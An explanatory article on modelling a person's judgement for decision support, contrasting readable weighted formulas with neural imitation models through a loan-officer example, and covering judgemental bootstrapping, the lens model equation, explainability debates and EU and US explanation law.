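# Explainable decision models and black-box imitation of human judgement in decision support

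## Two ways to model a person's judgement

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person make a decision, such as whether to lend money or admit a patient to hospital. It supplies a recommendation or a probability, sometimes with reasons, and the person makes the final decision. Many of these programs base their recommendations on past human judgements. A bank may want its new staff to decide more like its experienced ones, or it may have no usable record of how past decisions turned out. There are two ways to build a model from a person's past judgements. One is to fit a short formula whose numbers can be read as the importance of each consideration. The other is to train a flexible model, typically a neural network, until it gives the answers the person would give, even though nobody can say what its individual numbers mean.

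Suppose a loan officer, Anna, has approved or refused 2,000 applications. For each one, the bank's files record the applicant's income, the share of that income that already goes on debt, and the number of years in the current job. These are the factors, which are recorded features of a case that may affect the judgement (psychologists mostly call them cues). Anna is the expert, meaning the person whose judgements the model has to match, whether or not she is a good judge of borrowers. Her newer colleagues, who will consult the program when they decide, are its users.

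A parametric decision model has a form that the builder states in advance, with few enough parameters that a person can read what each one does. For Anna it might be a weighted sum:

score = −2 + 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.06 × debt share in percentage points + 0.2 × years in job

Each multiplier is a weight, the parameter that sets how far a change in one factor moves the model's answer. The score is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that Anna approves divided by the probability that she refuses. If she would approve 80 of 100 similar applicants, the log-odds is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39; an even chance gives zero. Log-odds are convenient here because they can take any value, as a sum can, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. An applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt share of 30 per cent and four years in the job scores −2 + 2 − 1.8 + 0.8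 = −1, which converts to a 27 per cent chance of approval. If the debt share were 10 per cent, the score would be 0.2, a 55 per cent chance.

In fitting, the computer searches for the parameter values that bring the model's answers as close as possible to Anna's. For approve-or-refuse decisions, it usually looks for the values that make her decisions most probable under the model. For ratings on a scale, which early psychology studies usually used, it minimises the squared differences between the model's ratings and hers.

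The bank can also train a neural network on the same files. The network passes the three factors through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A modest network with two layers of 32 units has 1,217 parameters, compared with four in the formula, and no single parameter represents Anna's attitude to debt. But the network is more flexible. If Anna ignores job tenure for high earners but refuses anyone with heavy debts and less than a year in the job, the network can reproduce that pattern, while the formula averages over it unless the builder adds a term for it. A flexible model trained to reproduce an expert's answers is called an imitation model.

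A close fit to old decisions proves little, because with 1,217 parameters the network can partly memorise Anna's record, including the application she refused because she misread a figure. So the builder holds some cases back, fits the model on the rest, and checks how well it agrees with Anna on the held-back cases. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a 1976 study in which Roose and Doherty modelled the hiring judgements of 16 insurance agency managers. The company supplied 360 files with 66 factors each, and they used 200 for fitting and 160 for testing. On the test files, the correlation between model and manager ranged from 0.45 for the least predictable manager to 0.70 for the most predictable (1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step).

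Doherty and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the managers' inconsistency. It could also mean that a manager follows a pattern a weighted sum cannot express. To tell these explanations apart, the expert has to judge the same cases twice. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had two people rate the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then rate them again several days later. One judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.876, and a weighted sum correlated with the ratings at 0.948. Once Hoffman allowed for the judge's unreliability, no variation was left for a better model to explain. For the other judge, about 18 per cent of the variation remained, so a more complicated model might improve on the weighted sum.

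Unlike the models described so far, an outcome model predicts what later happened, such as whether Anna's borrowers repaid, rather than what an expert said. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) calls this an "ecological model". The bank would fit it to repayment records, without using Anna's opinion. An outcome model can be a four-number formula or a vast network, so choosing what to predict is separate from choosing whether the model is readable.

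### A readable model is not a picture of the expert's mind

With the weighted sum, the formula is the whole calculation. Anyone who can multiply can see that debt took 1.8 points off the applicant's score. The network offers nothing like that, so a builder who wants reasons from it adds a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after training. The method might nudge the debt share up and down, record how far the network's answer moves, and print "refused mainly because of debt". That sentence is a claim about the network, and it can be false of the network. (A faithful explanation is one that correctly states what made the model give its answer.)

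Neither the formula nor the explanation of the network establishes how Anna thinks, however well either model predicts her judgements. She may, for example, look at the debt share first and glance at the rest only if that share is 35 per cent or less.

Reading the weights as a record of the judge's attention is also risky for more mundane reasons. Job tenure has the largest of the three weights in the formula only because a year is a bigger unit than a percentage point. Putting the factors on a common scale fixes this but leaves a worse problem, which Hoffman illustrated with numbers. In his example, one factor correlates at 0.4 with the judgements, a second doesn't correlate with them at all, and the two factors correlate at 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting equation gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.57. The second factor would get its weight of −0.57 even if the judge had never seen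 it. Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by that factor's own correlation with the judgements, then divide by the squared correlation between the equation's predictions and the judgements. The resulting "relative weights" sum to 1, and in this example they are 1 and 0.

Hoffman argued that even a model with perfect predictions and sensible weights would not reveal the mental process. In his example, X + Y predicts a judge's ratings with 95 per cent accuracy. The square root of X² + 2XY + Y² predicts them equally well, because it equals X + Y whenever that sum is not negative. It is implausible that the judge squares numbers and takes roots, but the ratings alone give no reason to prefer the explanation that the judge adds.

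The term "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so chemical analysis gives them the same formula, but optical tests show that their crystals differ. Mineralogists describe calcite as a paramorph of aragonite. A paramorphic model of judgement is like the chemical formula. It is accurate at its own level of description and useful for prediction, but it is compatible with more than one underlying structure.

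In one of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He explained that he looked for patterns, treated some scores in pairs, and ignored scores near the average. Hoffman built a model from that description, which multiplied the paired scores and gave extra weight to extreme ones. Its predictions correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while those of a simple weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think they are more complex than they are, but noted that he was reporting on a sample of one. The result shows that a model built only to predict this psychologist's ratings could leave out the patterns, but by Hoffman's own argument it can't show that the psychologist was actually adding up weighted scores.

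Some psychologists want to model the process itself. Izydorczyk, in a doctoral thesis at Mannheim, tests computational models of how people combine pieces of information into a quantitative judgement. This work needs evidence that can distinguish between two processes with similar outputs. A bank that only wants to know what Anna would say doesn't need that evidence.

### What experts do and what they ought to do

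Anna's formula is a descriptive model of what she would do. Fitting it more closely to her past decisions does not answer the prescriptive question of what she should do. If she marks people down for changing jobs because she considers them flighty, a model that imitates her perfectly will pass that prejudice on to every user.

A comparison with outcomes can expose some faults of this kind. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, reanalysed clinical psychologists' judgements of how disturbed psychiatric patients were, which they had based on the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. He compared weighted sums that predicted the psychologists' judgements with one that predicted the patients' diagnoses. The comparison showed that the psychologists gave too much weight to signs of pathology relative to signs of health,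 which their weights alone would not have shown.

An outcome model does not determine what to do. One bank may refuse a loan with a 10 per cent chance of default while another grants it, depending on what each stands to lose and whom it wants to serve. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a case in which people had confused the question of what a bullet would do with the question of what it should do. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides recruited ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers only what a bullet should achieve. Their criteria were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. The ballistics experts were asked only to rate each bullet on those criteria. Because the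 policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and injured people less, and the city council adopted it.

Descriptive models can still be used prescriptively if someone takes responsibility for the step from how people judge to how they should judge. Doherty and colleagues report that in 1978 Roose and Doherty had 42 members of a university's faculty assign salaries to profiles of colleagues that omitted gender. They fitted a regression formula to the salaries each judge assigned, applied the formulas to 349 real members of staff, and compared the results with actual pay. The differences pointed to a modest sex bias, and the university adjusted some salaries. In doing so, it treated its faculty's judgement, with gender removed, as the standard of fairness, which was a decision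 about values that the regression could not settle.

The same issue comes up when experts disagree. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count stable differences between judges as part of the unwanted variability in judgement. Doherty and colleagues object that these differences often come from people's goals and values and should be examined rather than removed. Their objection is strong when two loan officers want different things from the bank's lending, but weaker when both just want the money back, because repayment records can then show that one of them is wrong.

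### From corn judges to language models

The idea of writing a formula for someone's judgement is about a century old. Dawes traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who proposed using linear models to find out what was on corn judges' minds. Psychologists came to the idea three decades later, through a dispute over whether formulas or clinicians predicted outcomes better. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared predictions from a formula or table with those clinicians made "in the head", as Grove and Meehl later put it. Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 studies, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

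Dawes describes the formulas in Meehl's book as predicting outcomes, though some writers, including Kaufmann and Wittmann, also credit the book with models of the expert. Kenneth Hammond's work on clinicians in 1955 and Hoffman's 1960 paper introduced models of the judges themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers replaced the judge with the model, a practice known as judgemental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name). They mostly found that the model predicted outcomes better than the person it was based on. Dawes argued that this was because people are good at knowing which factors to look at but bad at combining them.

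Computer scientists meanwhile tried to get the expertise by asking experts for it. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines an expert system as a program that applies substantial knowledge of a specific area to solving problems. In the classic design, engineers interviewed experts at length and then wrote much of that knowledge by hand as if-then rules. Such rules are readable, but they record what experts say about their decisions rather than the decisions themselves. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) had already listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the field's important problems, and this work could take months or years. By 1986, Bobrow and colleagues were writing to bring inflated expectations in line with what projects had achieved.

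The judgement researchers had evidence that people struggle to describe their own policies. In the university salary study, 40 of the judges also stated the weights they thought they used, and for all 40 the fitted weights predicted their salary assignments on held-out cases better than the stated ones did. Negotiators who re-enacted a bitter 1971 strike at Dow Chemical misdescribed their own weights and misjudged those of opponents they had known for years. People can sometimes recognise their own policies, however. When Reilly and Doherty (1989) showed 11 accounting students a table of 40 people's fitted weights for job offers, seven picked out their own. Doherty and colleagues compare this to a person's own face, which they can recognise in a photograph but hardly describe. These studies tested weights, not if-then rules, so they apply to expert systems only by analogy, but they suggest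 that an interview is a poor way to uncover a policy the expert applies every day.

Models learned from records don't require an interview with the expert. From the 1980s onwards, programs that derived decision trees from stored cases, and then neural networks, took over much of the work of rule-writers. People could read some of the shorter trees, but not the networks. Language models are the latest flexible models used to imitate human judgement. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text and can train them further on people's recorded choices. Unlike Anna's small network, a language model can respond to a request for reasons with a fluent paragraph. This may read just like an expert's own account, but its fluency is not evidence that the reasons in it produced the answer.

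## When a decision-support system needs an explanation

The same lending model may have to be explained to a loan officer who wants to override a recommendation, an applicant disputing a refusal, a manager rewriting the lending policy and an inspector looking for discrimination. The model's weights are a good explanation for some of them, but others need the reasons for a single decision or a statement of what would have changed it. It helps to know who will ask before choosing the model, because an unreadable network can support some of these explanations much better than others.

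### The people who ask

The user decides whether to follow the advice, so she needs an explanation she can check against what she already knows. Suppose the program recommends refusing an applicant and shows that debt lowered his score the most. If he has just given her a letter confirming that he cleared the debt last week, she has a good reason to override the recommendation. She would not have known from the recommendation alone that the letter mattered, and if she had seen only the model's weights, she would have had to calculate the debt's effect herself. It is most useful to show her the reasons for each recommendation, along with a list of the factors in the model so that she can notice what is missing.

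Intensive-care staff asked for much the same thing. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held two online group interviews of about 35 minutes each with four nurses and three resident doctors from a teaching hospital in Bristol. One doctor was uncomfortable with a program recommending any action, and preferred to see the data and decide. Another would trust a list of factors that supported discharge more than repeated messages that the patient could go. A nurse thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this", but one of the doctors warned that a person who sees three options may never think of a fourth. The group wanted a short summary with more detail a click away, inside software they already open on ward rounds.

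These clinicians rely on much that is not in the vital signs. They look at the patient from the end of the bed, ask whether the receiving ward will have enough staff at the weekend, and hesitate to discharge someone who has already come back to intensive care three or four times. A program that uses only vital signs could give a faithful explanation of its recommendation to discharge that omits the best reason for keeping the patient. Clark and colleagues therefore recommend showing this kind of context next to the explanation. Their evidence is thin, since they interviewed seven people once, none of them consultants. It also shows only what clinicians say they want, and it would take an experiment to show whether getting it improves their decisions.

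Unlike the user, the applicant cannot override the recommendation. He can correct the record, argue, or apply again later, and for these purposes the most useful explanation is usually a statement of what would have changed the answer. The applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt share of 30 per cent and four years in the job scored −1 under Anna's formula. If the program recommends approval at zero or above, he would have been recommended for approval with an income of 60,000, a debt share of about 13 per cent, or nine years in the job, with everything else unchanged. If he knows that his debt share is really 10 per cent, he can tell that the error changed the recommendation.

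The builder can get the same kind of statement from a neural network by making small changes to its inputs, and anyone with access to the network can check the result. But a list of single changes leaves out combinations that would also have been enough, such as an income of 50,000 with a debt share of 21 per cent. It also doesn't show whether job tenure ought to count at all, which the applicant may want to dispute.

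The bank is responsible for the policy and has to be able to change it, so the weights are more useful to it than any number of explanations of individual decisions. Suppose its managers decide to stop marking people down for changing jobs. The formula shows that each year in the job adds 0.2, and they can delete that term. If applicants average six years, this lowers the average score by 1.2, so the managers would also add 1.2 to the constant to avoid accidentally refusing many more people. They should not simply refit the formula to Anna's old decisions without the job factor, because people who have been in their jobs longer often earn more, and the weight on income would absorb part of the preference they were trying to remove. A network has no such term to delete, so the bank would have to change the training examples, retrain the network, and test whether the preference had gone.

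An auditor needs the weights too, but should not have to trust the owner's account of them. The owner can help most by providing the model itself, so that the auditor can run it on pairs of applications that differ in one respect and compare the results with a log of past recommendations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) empowers the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, to order operators within its remit to provide both access and explanations, and to appoint independent auditors. Its remit covers certain systems built on general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms, so it would not normally include a bank's small network.

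### Whether high stakes call for a readable model

Some researchers oppose explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that builders should instead use models that are readable from the start, and that post-hoc explanations are likely to prolong bad practice. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would itself be a readable model, so the black box would be unnecessary. If the explanation doesn't always match, it is wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. She also argued that people struggle to combine a black box's score with information from outside the database. A loan officer who hears that the applicant's employer is about to close can't judge how far to discount the score unless she knows how much the job contributed to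 it.

Rudin also argued that a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box, which can be tested by measurement. In their tutorial *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson advise against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and doubt that black boxes ever are. As a warning, they cite the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a black-box model from an outside company.

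The tutorial's definition of a black box includes any proprietary model, as well as any model too complicated to understand. Anna's four-number formula would be a black box to an applicant if the bank kept it secret, and the bank would fix that by disclosing the formula rather than simplifying it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, disputes the view that doctors should not rely on systems whose outputs cannot be explained. London pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or mistaken, so a convincing explanation can lend support to a harmful treatment. When causal knowledge is this unreliable, London argued, being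 able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify it empirically.

The aspirin comparison is limited because doctors who could not explain aspirin still had evidence of what it did to patients. An imitation model's test score measures only agreement with the expert, so a network that matches Anna on 95 per cent of held-out applications has not met London's standard.

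The strength of each argument depends on whether anyone can check the advice. Suppose a program searches a patient's records and flags a dangerously high potassium result that the team has overlooked. The doctor opens the result and sees within seconds whether the flag is correct. Although the stakes are high, she doesn't need to know how the network found the result, and a readable model that found fewer of these results would be worse for patients. Rudin's rule seems too strict here. But the doctor can only check the flags she receives. If the program misses a dangerous result, she sees no flag, just as when all the results are normal. The hospital can find out how often this happens only by testing the program on records that people have searched thoroughly, so tested accuracy matters even where individual flags are easy to check.

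A recommendation to refuse a loan is very different. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its repayment records cover only those it approved. It could lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but that costs money and few banks would do it happily. Without such a test, London's argument has little to work with, and Rudin's is much stronger. Managers who can read the weights can at least find one they would be ashamed to defend. (Readable weights may still be wrong, of course.)

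No one can verify on the day that a patient is safe to leave intensive care, but a hospital can count deaths and readmissions among several hundred patients and learn whether a program's discharge advice is good on average. That supports London's case for using the program. But a good average doesn't show whether a particular patient, with a rare condition or a history missing from the data, is an exception. To judge that, the doctor needs to see what went into the recommendation. "High stakes" therefore seems too coarse a test for demanding a readable model. The case for one is strongest when people can check neither the individual answer nor the system's track record.

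### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, they can demand human intervention, put forward their view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading interpretation of that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

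The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency cited trade secrecy when the data protection authority ordered it to explain the assessment. It told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal hard to understand.

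A court in Vienna, which had to enforce an earlier ruling in CK's favour, appointed an expert to say what the agency must hand over. The expert's list was roughly what an auditor would ask for. It included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

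The Court of Justice reasoned that a person needs the information mainly to contest the decision. The company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The duty applies even when the calculation is complex. The Court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the national court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the good score it had disclosed did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

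A builder therefore cannot satisfy the duty with a readable model alone. Most applicants would learn little from a letter that printed Anna's formula and explained log-odds. The judgment also does not prohibit models that nobody can read, provided the company can still give a true and intelligible account of what they did with the person's data. The formula makes that account easier to produce and defend.

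The Court required a company that claims trade-secret protection to submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It rejected the Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

These rules may apply to decision support even when a human takes the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the Court's earlier judgment in SCHUFA (2023), which concerned another credit agency. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank that buys in scores and nearly always follows them therefore cannot count on a human signature to keep them outside the rules. The position is less clear when the bank calculates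 the score itself and its officers often depart from it.

The EU AI Act addresses decision support more directly. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a human is involved. A person can demand an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Under Article 86(3), however, the right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, and one contributor to the research programme AlgoSoc expects it to remain secondary to the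 GDPR. It may be most useful for the decisions that the GDPR leaves out, those in which a person really weighs the program's advice.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The July 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which set out the high-risk classification and most of the duties attached to it. For the systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, under remedies, so the postponement does not affect it.

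Even so, the practical effect of the Article 86 right to an explanation is doubtful before December 2027. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Until they do, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The European Union also changed the rule for older systems, so the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs a credit model now and does not significantly change its design may therefore stay outside Article 86 for years.

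In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor that refuses an application to give specific reasons or to tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. This applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network produced the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the creditor must give the principal reasons and cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

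Even with a formula, choosing the principal reason takes care, because a factor lowers a score only relative to some baseline. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose all applicants average an income of 50,000, a debt share of 20 per cent and six years in the job. Our refused applicant then falls short by 0.5 points on income, 0.6 on debt and 0.4 on tenure, so the bank's letter would list debt first. If those who only just passed average 56,000, 24 per cent and four years, the shortfalls are 0.8, 0.36 and zero, and the main reason becomes income. Either letter would be true, but the bank should choose its method in advance, and users who see reasons on the screen should know which comparison it uses.

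### When an explanation adds little

An explanation helps little when the user can check the answer faster than she can read the explanation, as with the potassium result. It also helps little when mistakes are minor and reversible. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, machine learning developed largely for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. Someone shown an irrelevant advertisement can ignore it, and few people would want to read why it appeared.

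An explanation also does little for a user who knows nothing relevant beyond what the model uses. An officer who sees only the three numbers in the formula has no independent grounds for disagreeing with it. If the bank has tested an outcome model on similar applicants and it predicts repayment better than its officers do, an explanation may mainly give her reasons to reject good advice. She would benefit more from knowing how often the model is wrong, and for which kinds of applicant. The intensive-care doctor is in a stronger position because she has seen the patient and may know something the model does not.

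Explanations are also a poor substitute for testing. To find out whether its model predicts repayment, the bank needs repayment records, which even a clear explanation of each applicant's score will not provide.

These reasons for not showing explanations to the user don't remove the bank's obligations to the applicant, and they can even increase them. A bank that finds its officers add nothing to the score may tell them to follow it every time. The officers would then have no use for an explanation, but the score would have become an automated decision, and applicants could demand an explanation of it under the GDPR.

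## Whether to predict the expert or the outcome

If a bank has good repayment records, it may not need to model Anna's judgement. An outcome model fitted to those records, unlike a model of her judgement, can pick up things about borrowers that she never noticed. But this works only when someone has recorded the result and people agree on what a good result is. If either condition fails, the builder has to model judgements instead.

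Moral choices usually do not meet the second condition. Suppose a transplant team has one kidney and two suitable patients, one younger and one who has waited longer. The team can later find out how long the recipient lived, but not whether it chose the right person. If it fitted a model to survival records and gave every kidney to the patient with the better prediction, it would be deciding that only survival counts. If waiting time should count too, someone has to say how much, and the model's builder can learn this only from people's judgements.

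Some recorded outcomes are themselves judgements. A company's record of how well new staff perform, for example, is often a supervisor's opinion. In one of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected, 13 physicians rated the severity of patients' heart failure, and the researchers scored those ratings against the judgement of a single physician. A model fitted to that physician's judgement would still be a model of an expert, and its builder would need a reason to trust that physician over the 13.

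### The applicants Anna refused

Repayment records cover only people who got a loan, so collecting more records doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose 200 people with a debt share above 40 per cent apply, and 80 of them would default. Anna meets them all and lends to 50 who convince her, for instance by showing that their debts are nearly paid off. Only five of the 50 default. The bank keeps no notes of the meetings, so an outcome model trained on its repayment records predicts a default rate of 10 per cent for heavily indebted applicants, when the rate among all of them would be 40 per cent. If the bank then drops the meetings and relies on the model to lend to all 200, it will expect 20 defaults and get about 80.

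Testing the model on held-out cases would not reveal the error, because Anna approved those borrowers too. Comparing officers who disagree is a cheaper way to get evidence than lending at random to people the bank would normally refuse. If the bank assigns applications to officers at random, and one officer approves 80 per cent while Anna approves 60, that officer's borrowers include people Anna would have refused, and their repayments show how well such people repay. This still provides no evidence about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

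Anna's judgements don't have this gap, since she gave an answer on every application. A model of her can therefore predict fairly reliably what she would say about a heavily indebted applicant. But she may be wrong, because she has never seen what became of the people she refused either. For these applicants, the program should present its prediction as Anna's likely view. It should estimate the chance of repayment only for the kinds of people the bank has lent to.

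### How a model can beat the expert it copies

In judgemental bootstrapping, a model fitted to Anna's judgements would usually predict repayment better than Anna does. An equation Tucker published in 1964 explains how this surprising result can happen. It builds on the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who treated the judgement and the outcome as two separate functions of the same factors. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used the equation to compare results from five decades of research.

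Suppose Anna rates every applicant from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to all of them and records what share of each loan comes back. The builder fits two weighted sums to the same factors, one to predict her ratings and one to predict repayment. Neither fits perfectly, so each leaves an error:

rating = predicted rating + rating error

repayment = predicted repayment + repayment error

Five correlations describe the situation:

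- r is the correlation between Anna's ratings and repayment, which measures her accuracy.
- Re is the correlation between repayment and predicted repayment. It measures how well a weighted sum of the factors can predict the outcome.
- Rs is the correlation between Anna's ratings and her predicted ratings. Researchers call it consistency, although it is also low if she faithfully follows a rule that a weighted sum can't express.
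- G is the correlation between the predicted ratings and the predicted repayments. It is high when Anna's weights resemble the ones that actually predict repayment.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors.

To connect them, put ratings and repayments on scales with a variance of 1, so that the correlation between them equals their covariance. Each is a sum of two parts, so the covariance has four pieces. Least-squares fitting leaves errors that don't correlate with any of the factors, or with any weighted sum of them. The two pieces that pair a prediction with an error are therefore zero. That leaves the covariance of the two predictions and the covariance of the two errors. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which for the predictions are Re and Rs, and for the errors √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Hence:

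r = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

If the bank replaces Anna with her model, accuracy is the correlation between predicted ratings and actual repayment, which by the same reasoning is G·Re. The equation gives the same value when Rs is 1, so the model is as accurate as Anna would be if she applied her own weights exactly the same way every time.

If G = 0.8, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C is zero, Anna's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45, while her model's is 0.64. The outcome model's accuracy is 0.8, because its weights are the right ones for repayment. G can't exceed 1, so a weighted sum fitted to Anna can at best equal the one fitted to repayment on these cases. A bank with complete records would therefore gain no accuracy by modelling her this way.

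With these values, the square root is about 0.43, so each increase of 0.1 in C adds about 0.04 to Anna's accuracy. She becomes more accurate than her own model once C passes about 0.45. This threshold is lower for a more consistent judge or a less predictable outcome. It would be about 0.24 if Rs were 0.9, and about 0.19 if Rs stayed at 0.7 but Re fell to 0.5.

C is positive when Anna tends to be right to depart from her own weighted sum. Suppose she gives very low ratings to people who have both heavy debts and less than a year in the job, and such people do default more often than a weighted sum predicts. Both errors are then negative for the same applicants. A flexible model could learn this pattern because both factors are in the files. But Anna may also phone employers and hear which of them are about to close. Using this information in her ratings also raises C, but no model of the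 recorded factors can reproduce its effect, however flexible the model is.

The builder can tell the two apart by replacing both weighted sums with flexible models and measuring the correlation between the errors again on held-out cases. If the correlation falls, at least part of C came from patterns in the recorded factors. If much of it remains, Anna probably knows things that the files don't contain, and the bank should start recording them or let her use them.

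### The record of judgemental bootstrapping

Karelaia and Hogarth combined 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and that of their models averaged 0.64. G, Re and Rs each averaged close to 0.8, and C averaged only 0.05. These figures come from their working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

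The low average for C may understate what experts know. Many of the papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed zero for these. Also, 208 of the tasks came from laboratories, and only 50 of those had more than three factors. In a typical laboratory task, the researcher generates the outcome from the factors, so there is nothing else for a judge to know. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out the factor values themselves and 0.03 when the researcher supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices.

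As the equation implies, the model's lead over the judge was larger when C was smaller and when the outcome was more predictable, especially if it was more predictable than the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the lead was also larger when judges received the factor values ready-made, when the factors overlapped little, and when judges were less experienced or had no opportunity to learn the task. On this evidence, Anna's case is mixed. She reads the factors off a form and never learns about the people she refuses, which favours the model, but her experience and the overlap between income and job tenure favour her.

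Telling Anna which loans went bad may not improve her weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling judges the outcomes helped them to learn, but information about the task itself, such as the weights that really predict the outcome, did help. So a bank with a sound outcome model could use it to train its officers even if it never installs the model as an adviser.

Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn, because people making real decisions seldom get much feedback. Across their 52 tasks, the model's average advantage was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but 0.03 over experts, and the interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, which is compatible with no advantage over an expert like Anna.

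The average also hides the tasks in which the model did worse than the judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that the model did better in 42 tasks, but their task-by-task results show 35 gains, six ties and 11 losses. The largest losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, came when clinicians and students estimated IQ from responses to Rorschach inkblots. The insurance managers whom Roose and Doherty studied also predicted salesmen's success better than their models did, by 0.08, and polygraph examiners did better than theirs by 0.06. The largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, came from just eight students guessing people's scores on an attitude scale, and these raise the average for novices.

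Measurement error complicates the comparison further. Kaufmann and Wittmann recalculated the gain for 44 tasks using corrected values from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, an earlier study by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann. The correction raised the gain from 0.07 to 0.23, which they consider more accurate. But the corrected figure estimates the gain with better measurements, and a bank has to work with the ones it has. In these 44 tasks, the gain was larger for experts than for novices before the correction (0.13 against 0.02) and after (0.22 against 0.17), whereas novices had the larger gain in the analysis of all 52 tasks. Because the two analyses conflict, relying on either ranking would be rash.

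Both reviews measured the model's accuracy by G·Re, which researchers usually calculated on the same cases they had used to fit the weights. One study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection used 17 factors to model staff members' forecasts of violence by 33 prison inmates. With so few cases, the weights depend heavily on chance. If a staff member knew something useful about a few of those inmates, the model could gain accuracy by putting weight on whichever recorded factors those inmates happened to share, but the gain would disappear with the next group. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only a test on new cases can establish a model's validity. For Anna, this means fitting the model to some of her ratings, then comparing its accuracy with hers on other applicants whose repayments the bank knows.

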